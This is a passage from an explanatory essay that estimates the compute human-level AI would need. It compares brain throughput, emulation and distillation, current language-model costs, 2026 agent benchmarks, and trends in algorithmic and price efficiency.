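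That estimate fails if a program has to track the underlying chemistry constantly to know when a synapse should change. Eve Marder, who studies small nerve circuits in crabs and lobsters, stresses that fast and slow processes in the nervous system interact. Konrad Kording has suggested that brains may also learn by adjusting their ion channels, which are much more numerous than synapses. Either possibility could add orders of magnitude to the compute a simulation needs. Both would matter less for human-level AI, which needs some way to learn new tasks but doesn't have to use the brain's.

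### The worm that nobody can simulate

The usual counterexample to simple models is the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 mapped neurons. Stephen Larson of the OpenWorm simulation project told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does. More recent models can reproduce its basic movements, but they can't learn because their synapses don't change. If simple models fail for this worm, it seems rash to rely on them for the human brain, which has 86 billion neurons.

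Modellers failed mainly because they lack the measurements that a wiring diagram leaves out, not because they lack computing power. Even if every worm neuron needed a network as large as Beniaguev's, all 302 together would take about 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, a small fraction of what one V100 can do.

The worm does weaken numerical estimates of the upper limit. Most successes with simple models come from systems like the retina, where researchers can control the input and know what the circuit is for, so they may not be typical.

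A system can be hard to understand even when its job takes little compute. *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* gives the example of about thirty neurons that produce rhythms in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Researchers have studied them for decades and still can't fully explain how they work, yet a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code. Another example is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a reconfigurable chip in the 1990s by repeatedly selecting the versions that best told two tones apart. That task is easy, and the circuit used just 37 logic gates, but how it works is very hard to explain. It used some of the gates in ways no engineer would choose, and it behaved differently on supposedly identical chips.

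The essay concludes that the main principles of human intelligence may be easier to understand than a worm's whole nervous system. Researchers know which abilities make up intelligence, such as holding a conversation or inventing a tool. But the worm's neurons might include adaptations to a situation that arises once in five generations, and researchers would have no way of recognising them.

This is a persuasive reply to the worm objection, but one line of code doesn't reproduce everything the crab's neurons do. Marder points out that their complicated chemistry helps the circuit move smoothly between rhythms. And a job that is easy to describe can still take a lot of compute, as factoring a large number does. The essay gives reasons to think people could write software for human-level AI without understanding every neuron, but not to think the software would need little compute.

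### Distilling an emulation

If someone built a working emulation, they might be able to shrink it through distillation, which means training a smaller network to copy the outputs of a larger one. Spieler and colleagues did something similar with a single cell. The 2026 analysis that estimated the savings from event-driven simulation also considered distilling a whole brain, but could not estimate how much compute this would save. It noted that Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is far below the compute needed for simulation, which suggests that savings are possible but does not guarantee them.

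A lot depends on what data the smaller network can learn from. If developers can divide the brain into regions and train a network to copy the spikes of each one, they have plenty of data, since a whole brain produces about 10¹¹ spikes a second. If they can use only behaviour, at 10 bits a second, a year of it comes to only about 40 megabytes. Generating that year of behaviour on 20,000 H100s, at $40,000 an hour, would cost about $350 million in real time, or $70 million if the emulation ran at five times human speed. It might also mean putting a conscious person through a year of life to produce training data.

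According to the analysis, distillation could probably capture a person's next few seconds of behaviour with a reasonable amount of compute. It is much less certain that distillation could capture how someone's memories and beliefs develop over months, because the network might need examples that last just as long. A distilled emulation could need much less compute than the original emulation but still more than the minimum for human-level intelligence, because a faithful copy of a person would keep any inefficiencies in how people think.

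## Whether AI could need less, or more, than the brain's throughput

Throughput describes how much processing one particular system does each second, and a different system might do the same work in fewer steps or need many more. So even if roughly 10¹⁴ spikes reach synapses in a human brain every second, it doesn't follow that a machine needs at least 10¹⁴ operations a second to do what the brain does.

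Some tasks need far fewer operations than the brain performs. Christiano pointed out in 2018 that playing chess much better than any human takes a "brain" much smaller than an insect's. Neural networks that play at this level probably have fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. But human-level AI has to do every task a person can do, so the compute it needs depends on the most demanding one. The brain's throughput could still be the minimum if even one task takes nearly all of the brain's operations and no program could do it with fewer.

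### What evolution had to work with

The brain evolved under limits that engineers don't face. It runs on about 20 W, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres a second, roughly a million times slower than signals travel between computer chips.

Not all of these limits suggest that AI could need less compute than the brain. An animal whose neurons fire needlessly has to find more food, so a tight energy budget is a reason to expect few wasted operations in the brain. A limit on head size explains why the brain isn't bigger, but it gives no reason to think a machine could do the same work with less compute.

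The brain's slow signals are a better argument that AI could need less throughput, because they may force the brain to do extra work. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the cerebellum is largely a workaround for slow signals. If he is right, a machine with fast signals could do without a cerebellum, but the saving would probably be modest, because the cerebellum uses only a small share of the brain's energy.

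Brains also can't copy what one part has learned into another part. An artificial image network can learn one edge detector and apply it everywhere in a picture. The visual cortex has hundreds of thousands of small patches, each handling a bit of the visual field, and Byrnes thinks each one has to learn edge detection separately. Sharing a detector saves memory and training but little running compute, because the program still has to apply the detector at every position.

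An AI that only did desk work could leave out a large part of what the brain does, if Sauerbrei and Pruszynski are right that controlling movement occupies most neurons. Byrnes makes a much smaller allowance, guessing that irrelevant processing, such as the sense of smell, accounts for perhaps a factor of two in compute.

AI might save more compute on tasks that evolution never selected for. People have practised science for too short a time for their brains to have adapted to it. Christiano thought it conceivable that an intelligence no more sophisticated than a crow's, but designed for science and engineering, could beat humans at both. *On AI and Compute*, an essay from 2019, points out that human brains are badly suited to arithmetic, and suggests they are probably not much better suited to general thinking. But chess and arithmetic are unusually favourable examples. They have fixed rules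 and answers that are easy to check, which is partly why programmers found compact methods for them so early.

### Byrnes's gaming PC

In January 2023 Byrnes gave odds for the case that AI could need less. He gave a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC of the time, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He gave an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC sold in 2033 could run one at at least a fifth of human speed. Both estimates assume that researchers have widely known how to build such an AI for about three years, which allows time for its software to improve.

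He began with Carlsmith's estimate based on neurons and took the low end of most of its inputs:

10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1–1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP per spike = 10¹³–10¹⁴ FLOP/s

Carlsmith allowed up to 10¹⁵ synapses and 100 FLOP per spike. Byrnes thought the higher synapse count came partly from treating every neuron like a large cell in the cortex. He chose one FLOP per spike because a neuron's complicated chemistry might amount to a few simple logical steps, such as AND and OR. He then divided by perhaps another 100 to account for writing the brain's algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons, but admitted he had no justification for that number.

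That last discount partly counts the same saving twice, since one FLOP per spike already assumes a program that ignores most of what neurons do. But his conclusion hardly depends on the discount, because he treats 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit and the RTX 4090 can perform 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

Memory was the harder part. Byrnes guessed that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge found in large language models, such as grammar and facts about celebrities. He thought GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would compress to about 100 gigabytes and still hold 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person. One person's knowledge of this kind would then take up one gigabyte, and the whole cortex would store about ten. The card can read ten gigabytes 100 times a second, which he thought was very likely fast enough.

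In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to about 100 gigabytes, after a commenter reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He said this left his conclusion unchanged. At the upper end, though, most of the data would not fit in an RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes of memory, so the PC would have to fetch it from elsewhere, which is much slower.

Byrnes also acknowledged that he had confused the information a brain has stored with the capacity it needs for learning. A large network compressed after training usually works better than one that was small from the start. He suggested that the spare capacity keeps track of many possible ideas about the world, nearly all of them wrong, in case evidence for one accumulates. He guessed that fewer than 1% of the spikes reaching synapses are involved in this, and he kept his original probabilities.

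### Objections to the estimate

One commenter objected that Byrnes's argument assumes its conclusion, because it works only if a language model from 2022 already stored everything needed for human-level language.

Other commenters thought the program would have to represent every synapse. A computer engineer allowed one byte for each of 68 trillion synapses, which would fill the memory of nearly 3,000 RTX 4090 graphics cards. Another commenter pointed out that the brain's sparse connections are a poor fit for such a card, because a dense table of the connections would need at least ten entries, mostly zeros, for every real synapse. Updating 10¹⁵ entries 100 times a second takes 10¹⁷ operations a second. Byrnes replied that a program could do what a group of neurons does without having a part for each neuron or synapse.

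The researcher known as davidad estimated about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, and took Byrnes to be assuming about one. He said his figure would be much lower without learning and memory. To account for those, he pictured about ten interacting quantities inside each compartment of a neuron, changing about 100 times a second. His estimate for the whole brain comes to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 1,200 RTX 4090s.

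The disagreement is mainly about whether programmers will understand the brain's methods well enough to replace its circuits with something more compact. Byrnes's own main doubt is similar. Researchers might miss an important principle the brain uses, build human-level AI anyway with far more compute, and still not have found the principle several years later.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a much higher estimate than Byrnes. The median among 108 people was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for an AI on a par with humans, measured five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes suspected that Metaculus's test was easier than his own and that a very large language model might pass it by brute force. An easier test can lead to a higher estimate if people expect developers to pass it sooner and with cruder software.

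Some estimates are far below Byrnes's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thought a superintelligence could probably program a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, to think as well and as fast as a human. Byrnes found no written argument for this claim. A critic replied that even a few operations on each pixel of a live video would be too much for a 286. This kind of minimum is much more reliable than one based on the brain's throughput, because any system that sees has to process its input, however efficient its software is.

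### Why AI could need as much or more

In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, Christiano argues that the minimum computation needed to match human abilities is not far below the brain's own. He reasons that people do many different tasks, each with many possible inputs, and that most methods are close to the best possible for at least some inputs. He therefore thinks there is probably a case where the brain uses a large part of its resources and no method could beat it by more than a factor of ten or a hundred.

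He compares this with a computer from the 1960s. It was slow, but its best programs for sorting a list were nearly as efficient as any sorting program can be. He also mentions the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps for *n* variables. Other methods are vastly faster on many formulas, but most computer scientists think that no method does much better than trying every combination on the hardest ones.

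This argument that such a case exists is plausible, but the case may not matter to anyone. It could be an odd visual puzzle that never comes up at work. An AI that failed only on such puzzles would not meet the strict definition of human-level AI, but it would have nearly all the economic effects of one that did. Even if the argument is right, the factor of 100 it allows is large. If the brain's work corresponds to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the minimum could be 10¹³ FLOP/s.

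Christiano also thinks that a machine could make up for less computation with more communication. He estimates that at most 10⁹ bytes a second travel long distances across the brain. A V100 GPU can exchange 3 × 10¹¹ bytes a second with other chips, about 300 times as much. If adding computation without adding communication helps less and less, a machine that moves data faster might match the brain with less computation.

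The achieved amount could also exceed the brain's throughput simply because the software is worse. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s should be enough for anything a human brain can do, given an algorithm as good as the brain's. But Erdil expects the first human-level systems to have worse algorithms and to compensate with more compute. Companies can do this because their hardware, unlike the brain, doesn't have to fit in a skull.

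### Moravec's paradox

The brain may use its operations more efficiently for some tasks than for others. In 1988 Moravec observed that computers could easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He explained this by evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so human brains are very good at seeing and people find it easy. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old.

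Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, adds that natural selection must also have rewarded improvement in an ability, however old the ability is. Communication is old, for instance, but an animal gains little from communicating well if the others around it can't. Computers now exchange information far faster than people do.

Erdil also argues that evolution could shape only the brain's general layout, basic instincts and methods of learning, because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, much too little to set the strengths of 100 trillion synapses. If the brain has an advantage in perception and movement, that advantage probably comes from learning well from limited experience rather than from a huge store of inherited knowledge.

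Erdil suggests judging how strongly evolution has optimised a skill by how much people differ in it. Almost everyone can walk across a room, but some mathematicians are many times as productive as others with the same training. Large differences suggest weak selection, and he expects AI to catch up sooner on skills where people differ widely. He therefore predicted that AI would take over much of software engineering and scientific reasoning before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

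If he is right, brain throughput is a better guide to the compute needed for perception and movement than for abstract reasoning. A system that only had to do research might need much less compute than the brain, while a robot that could also repair a car might need as much or more.

However, a skill can be hard to program and still take little compute once someone finds the right program. Programmers struggled with image recognition for decades, yet the classifier in Carlsmith's comparison matches human speed at about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Moravec's paradox is mostly evidence about how long it takes to find good software, and weaker evidence about how much compute that software will use.

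The paradox may not be true. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. If they look only at the remaining tasks, which are easy for one and hard for the other, the paradox will seem true. The essay also argues that reasoning may not be a separate skill, since it may depend on everything animals' brains learned to do earlier.

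The objection about sampling is a good one. The essay also warns against assuming that robotics will stay hard, and recent results support this. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a test of robot control in simulation, up from 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The essay's view that AI still can't reason well enough to replace experts in open-ended research holds up less well now that AI systems do a good deal of research work.

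### How much compute current models use

Language models make it possible to compare the brain with software that does some of the same work. They process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model multiplies every parameter it uses by some number and adds the result to a running total. That is one multiplication and one addition, so the usual rule, as given in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025), is:

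running FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

The rule applies to tokens the model reads as well as tokens it writes. It leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which becomes significant for long texts. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only these active parameters count. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. GPT-3 used all of its 175 billion.

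To turn this into FLOP/s, one has to choose a speed. People speak at about 200 words a minute, according to Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, who allows two tokens per word. That is 6.7 tokens a second, so for GPT-3:

2 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ parameters × 6.7 tokens per second = 2.3 × 10¹² FLOP/s

This is about 1/400 of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the figure that *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* takes from Carlsmith as its benchmark for a human. DeepSeek-V3 is much more capable than GPT-3 and needs only 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, 1/2,000 of the benchmark.

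The comparison is unfair to the brain, which does many other things during a conversation. Byrnes tried to correct for this by comparing GPT-3 with only a tenth of the cortex. He allowed 0.3 seconds for a thought and assumed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole cortex, so a tenth of it would perform 3 × 10¹² FLOP. A forward pass through GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, and the backward pass that a model needs for learning brings the total to about 10¹². Byrnes used 3 × 10¹¹ for both passes together, so he concluded that GPT-3 did ten times as much thinking per FLOP. The corrected advantage is a factor of three, which is negligible given how rough the other numbers are.

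Talking speed is also the wrong standard when a model does most of its work before it answers. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps that the user may never see, and companies now run many copies of a model on the same problem. The fair comparison takes all the tokens used on a task and divides them by the time a person would need for it:

FLOP/s at human speed = 2 × active parameters × total tokens ÷ human time in seconds

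The table applies this to GPT-3, DeepSeek-V3 and a hypothetical model with a trillion active parameters. The numbers of reasoning tokens and agents are only illustrative.

| How the model works | Tokens per second of human time | 37 billion active parameters | 175 billion | 1 trillion (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks without reasoning first | 6.7 | 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s | 2 × 10¹² | 1.3 × 10¹³ |
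| Uses 100 tokens for each one it says | 670 | 5 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1,000 agents, each using 50 tokens a second | 50,000 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁷ |

The same model can therefore use a small fraction of the benchmark or several times as much. Using a thousand agents is realistic, since Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 could coordinate more than that. But the last row assumes they take as long as a person would. If they finish a ten-hour job in one hour, the figures fall by a factor of ten.

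Erdil claims that leading AI systems already use more compute than the brain, both in training and when running. On these figures, that is true of a large team of agents but probably not of a single conversation. He also gives the example of a model that reads 50,000 words in ten seconds. DeepSeek-V3 would need at least 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to do that, which is close to the benchmark. A person would take over four hours to read the same text aloud, and at that speed the model would need 1/1,500 as many FLOP/s.

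The machine also has to be larger than these numbers indicate if it serves only one user. An H100 can read 3.3 × 10¹² bytes a second from its memory. If each parameter takes up one byte and requires two FLOP, the chip can perform less than 10¹³ FLOP/s, under 1% of its peak. Companies avoid this waste by processing many users' requests together, so that the chip reads each parameter once for all of them. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that language models run this way use less energy than the brain's roughly 6 joules per spoken word, though the brain reaches that figure while serving only one person.

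All of these figures would rise if human-level AI needed far larger models. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that it might take 10¹⁵ parameters, or perhaps 10¹⁸ or even 10²¹, because the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and its neurons are more complicated than artificial ones. A model that used all 10¹⁵ parameters for every token would need 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at talking speed. But the synapse count shows only what the brain uses, which may be more than AI needs. By the same reasoning, a program would need far more than 50 million parameters to beat every human at chess, yet 50 million are enough.

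### What the 2026 results show

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents do real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Fable 5.1 later scored 17.9%, and Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026.

Later that month, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how its researchers use coding agents. The company estimates that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

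Such scores can't be converted into a share of the brain's compute. *On AI and Compute* treats capability as compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. When a system fails at a task, either more compute or better software might fix it, and the score doesn't show which. Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score on freelance projects. Anthropic hasn't published the size of either model, and outsiders can't tell whether the newer one has more active parameters, uses more tokens per project or had better training. Its price per token is 20% lower, which is weak evidence against a large increase in compute per token.

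Prices can also put a rough upper limit on the size of a model when its developer doesn't disclose it. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens. At about $2 an hour, $40 would rent an H100 for 20 hours, which is enough for 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at the chip's peak speed. If Anthropic had similar costs and didn't sell at a loss, the model could use at most 7 × 10¹³ FLOP per token, or 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at talking speed. Newer chips do several times as much arithmetic per dollar, so the limit might be a few times 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The true figure is probably much lower, because chips rarely run at their peak and the price has to cover other costs and profit.

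Heavy users use tokens much faster than anyone talks. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers each use more than $7,000 worth a day, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a highest use of $23,000. At Fable 5.2's price, $7,000 would buy 175 million output tokens, or about 6,000 a second over an eight-hour day. Generating tokens at that rate would take 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a model with 37 billion active parameters and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for one with a trillion. Agents also read a lot of text, which is cheaper per token, so the number of tokens could be several times higher. Such a researcher may already be using about as much compute as Carlsmith's estimate for a brain. Researchers' use of agents has also been growing quickly, as Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use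 at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

Successes are easier to interpret than failures, because when a model of known size does a task as well as a person, its compute is an upper limit on what the task needs. For ordinary written conversation, that limit is below the brain's throughput, even if each spike counts as only one FLOP. The limit is much less certain for work that only the leading models can do, because it depends on those models' undisclosed sizes and on how many tokens they use.

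The failures don't show that AI needs more compute than the brain. A human engineer can both monitor a training run and write code for running models, using the same brain at about the same power. OpenAI's agents are far better at monitoring than at writing this code. If they use similar models for both, the difference probably comes more from training and software than from raw compute, though the coding tasks might also need many more tokens than the agents spent on them.

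## How better software lowers the cost

A slower computer running efficient software can match a faster one running inefficient software. If a program needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to work at human speed, a rewrite that makes it ten times as efficient reduces that to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Researchers often describe this in terms of "effective compute", the actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. The rewrite increases effective compute as much as using ten times the hardware would.

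Each such improvement brings the achieved amount closer to the minimum. Better software doesn't change the brain's throughput, which depends on the rate at which spikes reach synapses. It can also lower the compute needed to simulate a brain, as event-driven updating does, but that is a separate reduction.

Software can't always make up for poor hardware, and some software improvements had to wait for better hardware. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues that inefficient hardware, rather than a lack of investment, held back early AI research. It adds that today's huge collections of digital text exist only because computers became cheap enough for ordinary people to own.

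### Where the savings come from

Using only part of a network at a time saves compute. A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its layers into many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a model of this kind, does about 1/18 of the arithmetic that a dense model of the same size would do. But a smaller dense model could perform as well, so the saving for the same performance is less. Based on earlier studies, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the saving in training compute at only about twofold.

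A mixture of experts still needs enough memory to store all its experts, and the machine has to route tokens between them and keep them all busy. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that, among models whose parameters are public, dense models gave better value at the lowest levels of accuracy and mixtures of experts did better at higher ones. The mixtures were often newer, so other improvements may explain some of their advantage.

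Storing numbers less precisely saves memory and time. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 88 gigabytes at 4 bits. The FLOP count stays the same, but each operation takes less energy and less data has to move. But rounding errors can make the model worse, and developers have to work to prevent that. Byrnes (2026) points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the saving is also limited, because no number can take up less than one bit. Starting from 16 bits, the most anyone could save is a factor of 16.

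Distillation can save a lot of training compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute. The compute needed to run it fell by only about 40%, in line with the cut in parameters. The 3% also excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT needed to learn from.

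Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason language models have become cheaper to run. As the largest models improve, the small models trained on their outputs improve too and reach standards that once required a large model. However, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do better on benchmarks than their general ability would suggest.

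Better training data and methods can also let a smaller model match a larger one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, but it scores much higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. It has about 20 billion parameters, so it needs at most about an eighth as much compute per token as GPT-3. To achieve such gains, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on training data, including practice tasks for their models, according to Epoch AI's essay on software progress.

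Byrnes tried to divide up one large improvement. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, and a recent program, nanochat, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Byrnes guesses that the 600-fold saving breaks down like this:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

He did not check this split in detail, but it shows how easily a fall in cost can look like pure software progress when part of it comes from cheaper chips.

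A model can also hand exact work to an ordinary program. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand involves 100 products of single digits. If DeepSeek-V3 wrote out the steps in 300 tokens, it would use about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP. Calling a calculator program might take 30 tokens, or 2 × 10¹² FLOP, and the calculator itself uses almost no compute. The saving is only tenfold because the request takes far more compute than the multiplication. A request to add up a million numbers in a file is hardly any longer, so the saving is far larger. But this works only when somebody knows an exact procedure for the task, and nobody knows one for judging whether an essay is convincing.

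Some improvements make a model faster or cheaper without reducing its FLOP. For example, in speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which uses the chip's arithmetic units more fully. Byrnes notes that FlashAttention, a more efficient way to carry out a standard step in language models, made some training setups three times faster. These gains are also limited, because a chip cannot be more than 100% busy.

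### Moving compute from training to running

The long reasoning that many models do before they answer can replace some training compute, but users then pay for it every time:

total compute = training compute + (running compute per task × number of tasks)

The shift to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute would, according to an estimate that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues cite. Suppose a developer has a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and could get this improvement from either more training or reasoning. Increasing the training compute tenfold would take another 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding 10,000 reasoning tokens to each task would take 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per task for a model like DeepSeek-V3. Reasoning would use less compute in total until the model had done about 120 billion tasks. But each task would take many times more compute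 to run, so a method that saves training compute can increase the compute needed to run human-level AI.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects this burden to last. He bases this on a chart of scores on AIME, a school mathematics competition, that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much compute to run the model raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the first improvement through training would take 10,000 times as much compute.

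In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI agrees that reasoning is often the way to get an improvement with less compute, but doubts the factor of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's compute axes, and Ord estimated the slopes from only a few points. Better training methods can also change those slopes. The running cost of a given result also falls quickly once somebody has achieved it. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The newer model charged more per token, so the cost fell by a factor of about three even though the number of tokens fell by a factor of about nine.

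Meanwhile, the best available performance has become more expensive. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running leading models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models became larger and reasoned for longer. The first human-level AI might therefore need a great deal of compute to run, even if later versions soon need much less.

### How fast training has become more efficient

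The standard early measurement comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted statistical models to data on hundreds of language models, using the usual rule for training compute:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

By one estimate, the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the central rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 each year.

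The compute needed to run a model should fall more slowly than the compute needed to train it. When developers get more training compute, they usually divide it about equally between a larger model and more data, so the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute. If better software cuts the training compute needed 2.7-fold, compute per token therefore falls only about 1.6-fold. Developers can reduce it further by training a smaller model for longer than usual, but that uses some of the training compute they saved.

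Ho and colleagues also assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could change the result a lot, perhaps by an order of magnitude.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the gains. They trained small language models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. Multiplying the individual savings gave a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old design. The savings overlap, so multiplying published gains can greatly exaggerate the total.

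They also found that the largest gain depends on scale. The transformer beat the older LSTM by a factor of 7.9 when the target was easy and 29 when it was harder. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets gives a factor of 352. Other improvements, including a better balance between model size and data, bring the total gain from 2012 to 2023 to about 3,360. Ho and colleagues' method gives 22,000 for the same period. At a small scale of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only 20.

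The figure of 3,360 is uncertain because it is extrapolated from results on tiny models across about five orders of magnitude. But if gains grow with scale, some of the apparent yearly progress came from companies spending more on compute, not from new ideas. A human-level system would also be harder to shrink, since a smaller training run would benefit less from the same inventions.

Epoch AI's essay on software progress, whose author also worked on Ho and colleagues' study, now estimates that training efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. The estimate includes later stages of training, such as learning to reason, that the 2024 study left out. The essay acknowledges that tenfold sounds too high. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later software would be a million times as efficient, even though the two designs are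 fairly similar. Better data and gains that grow with scale may explain part of the difference.

### How fast running has become cheaper

Most of the evidence on running costs comes from prices. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives the example of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, a score of 75% cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

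Other studies have found slower falls:

| Source | What it tracks | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | The cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, *The Price of Progress* | The cost of running a benchmark, for the best-value models at each score | 5- to 10-fold |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) | List price per token, adjusted for capability, speed and other features | 3.4-fold |
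| Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence* | List price per token, adjusted for capability | 1.7-fold |

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Roodman follows whichever model is cheapest at each score, while Zhu estimates how prices changed across models of all abilities. Price per token also does not include any savings from models that need fewer tokens. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish that it fell, but he had suitable data for only 14 of the 87 models in Epoch AI's comparison.

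Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor Zhu's capability scale showed signs that newer models might have seen the questions during training. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it roughly halved the measured fall in prices under two of his three methods. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from models having trained on the test questions.

None of these figures measures FLOP directly. A price can fall because the software needs less compute, because chips are cheaper, or because companies accept a smaller profit. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They looked at models with public parameters, which any company can run, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. After dividing out the improvement in hardware prices, they found a software gain of about threefold a year.

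If software accounts for a factor of 3 out of a total of 5 to 10, chips and competition account for a factor of 1.7 to 3.3. Nobody seems to have split Roodman's figure this way. If chips and competition contributed as much there, a 13-fold fall would include a software gain of about 4- to 8-fold. That gain would still include fuller use of the chips, which lowers the price but not the number of FLOP.

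The timing of the price falls also suggests that profit margins contribute to them. The cost of achieving a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. Nils Lehr, a reader of their summary, asked how much of the fall came from investors subsidising AI companies' losses. A constant subsidy would make AI look cheaper without making its price fall faster, so subsidies explain the trend only if they have been growing.

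### From 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

Suppose developers have built a human-level system that needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and better software divides that amount by *g* each year. The time it takes to reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a hundredfold reduction, is

years = log 100 ÷ log *g*

| *g* | Years to reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Basis for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 9.8 | Ho and colleagues' training figure, after taking the square root |
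| 3 | 4.2 | The software gain in *The Price of Progress* |
| 4 | 3.3 | Low estimate of the software part of Roodman's figure |
| 8 | 2.2 | High estimate of the same |
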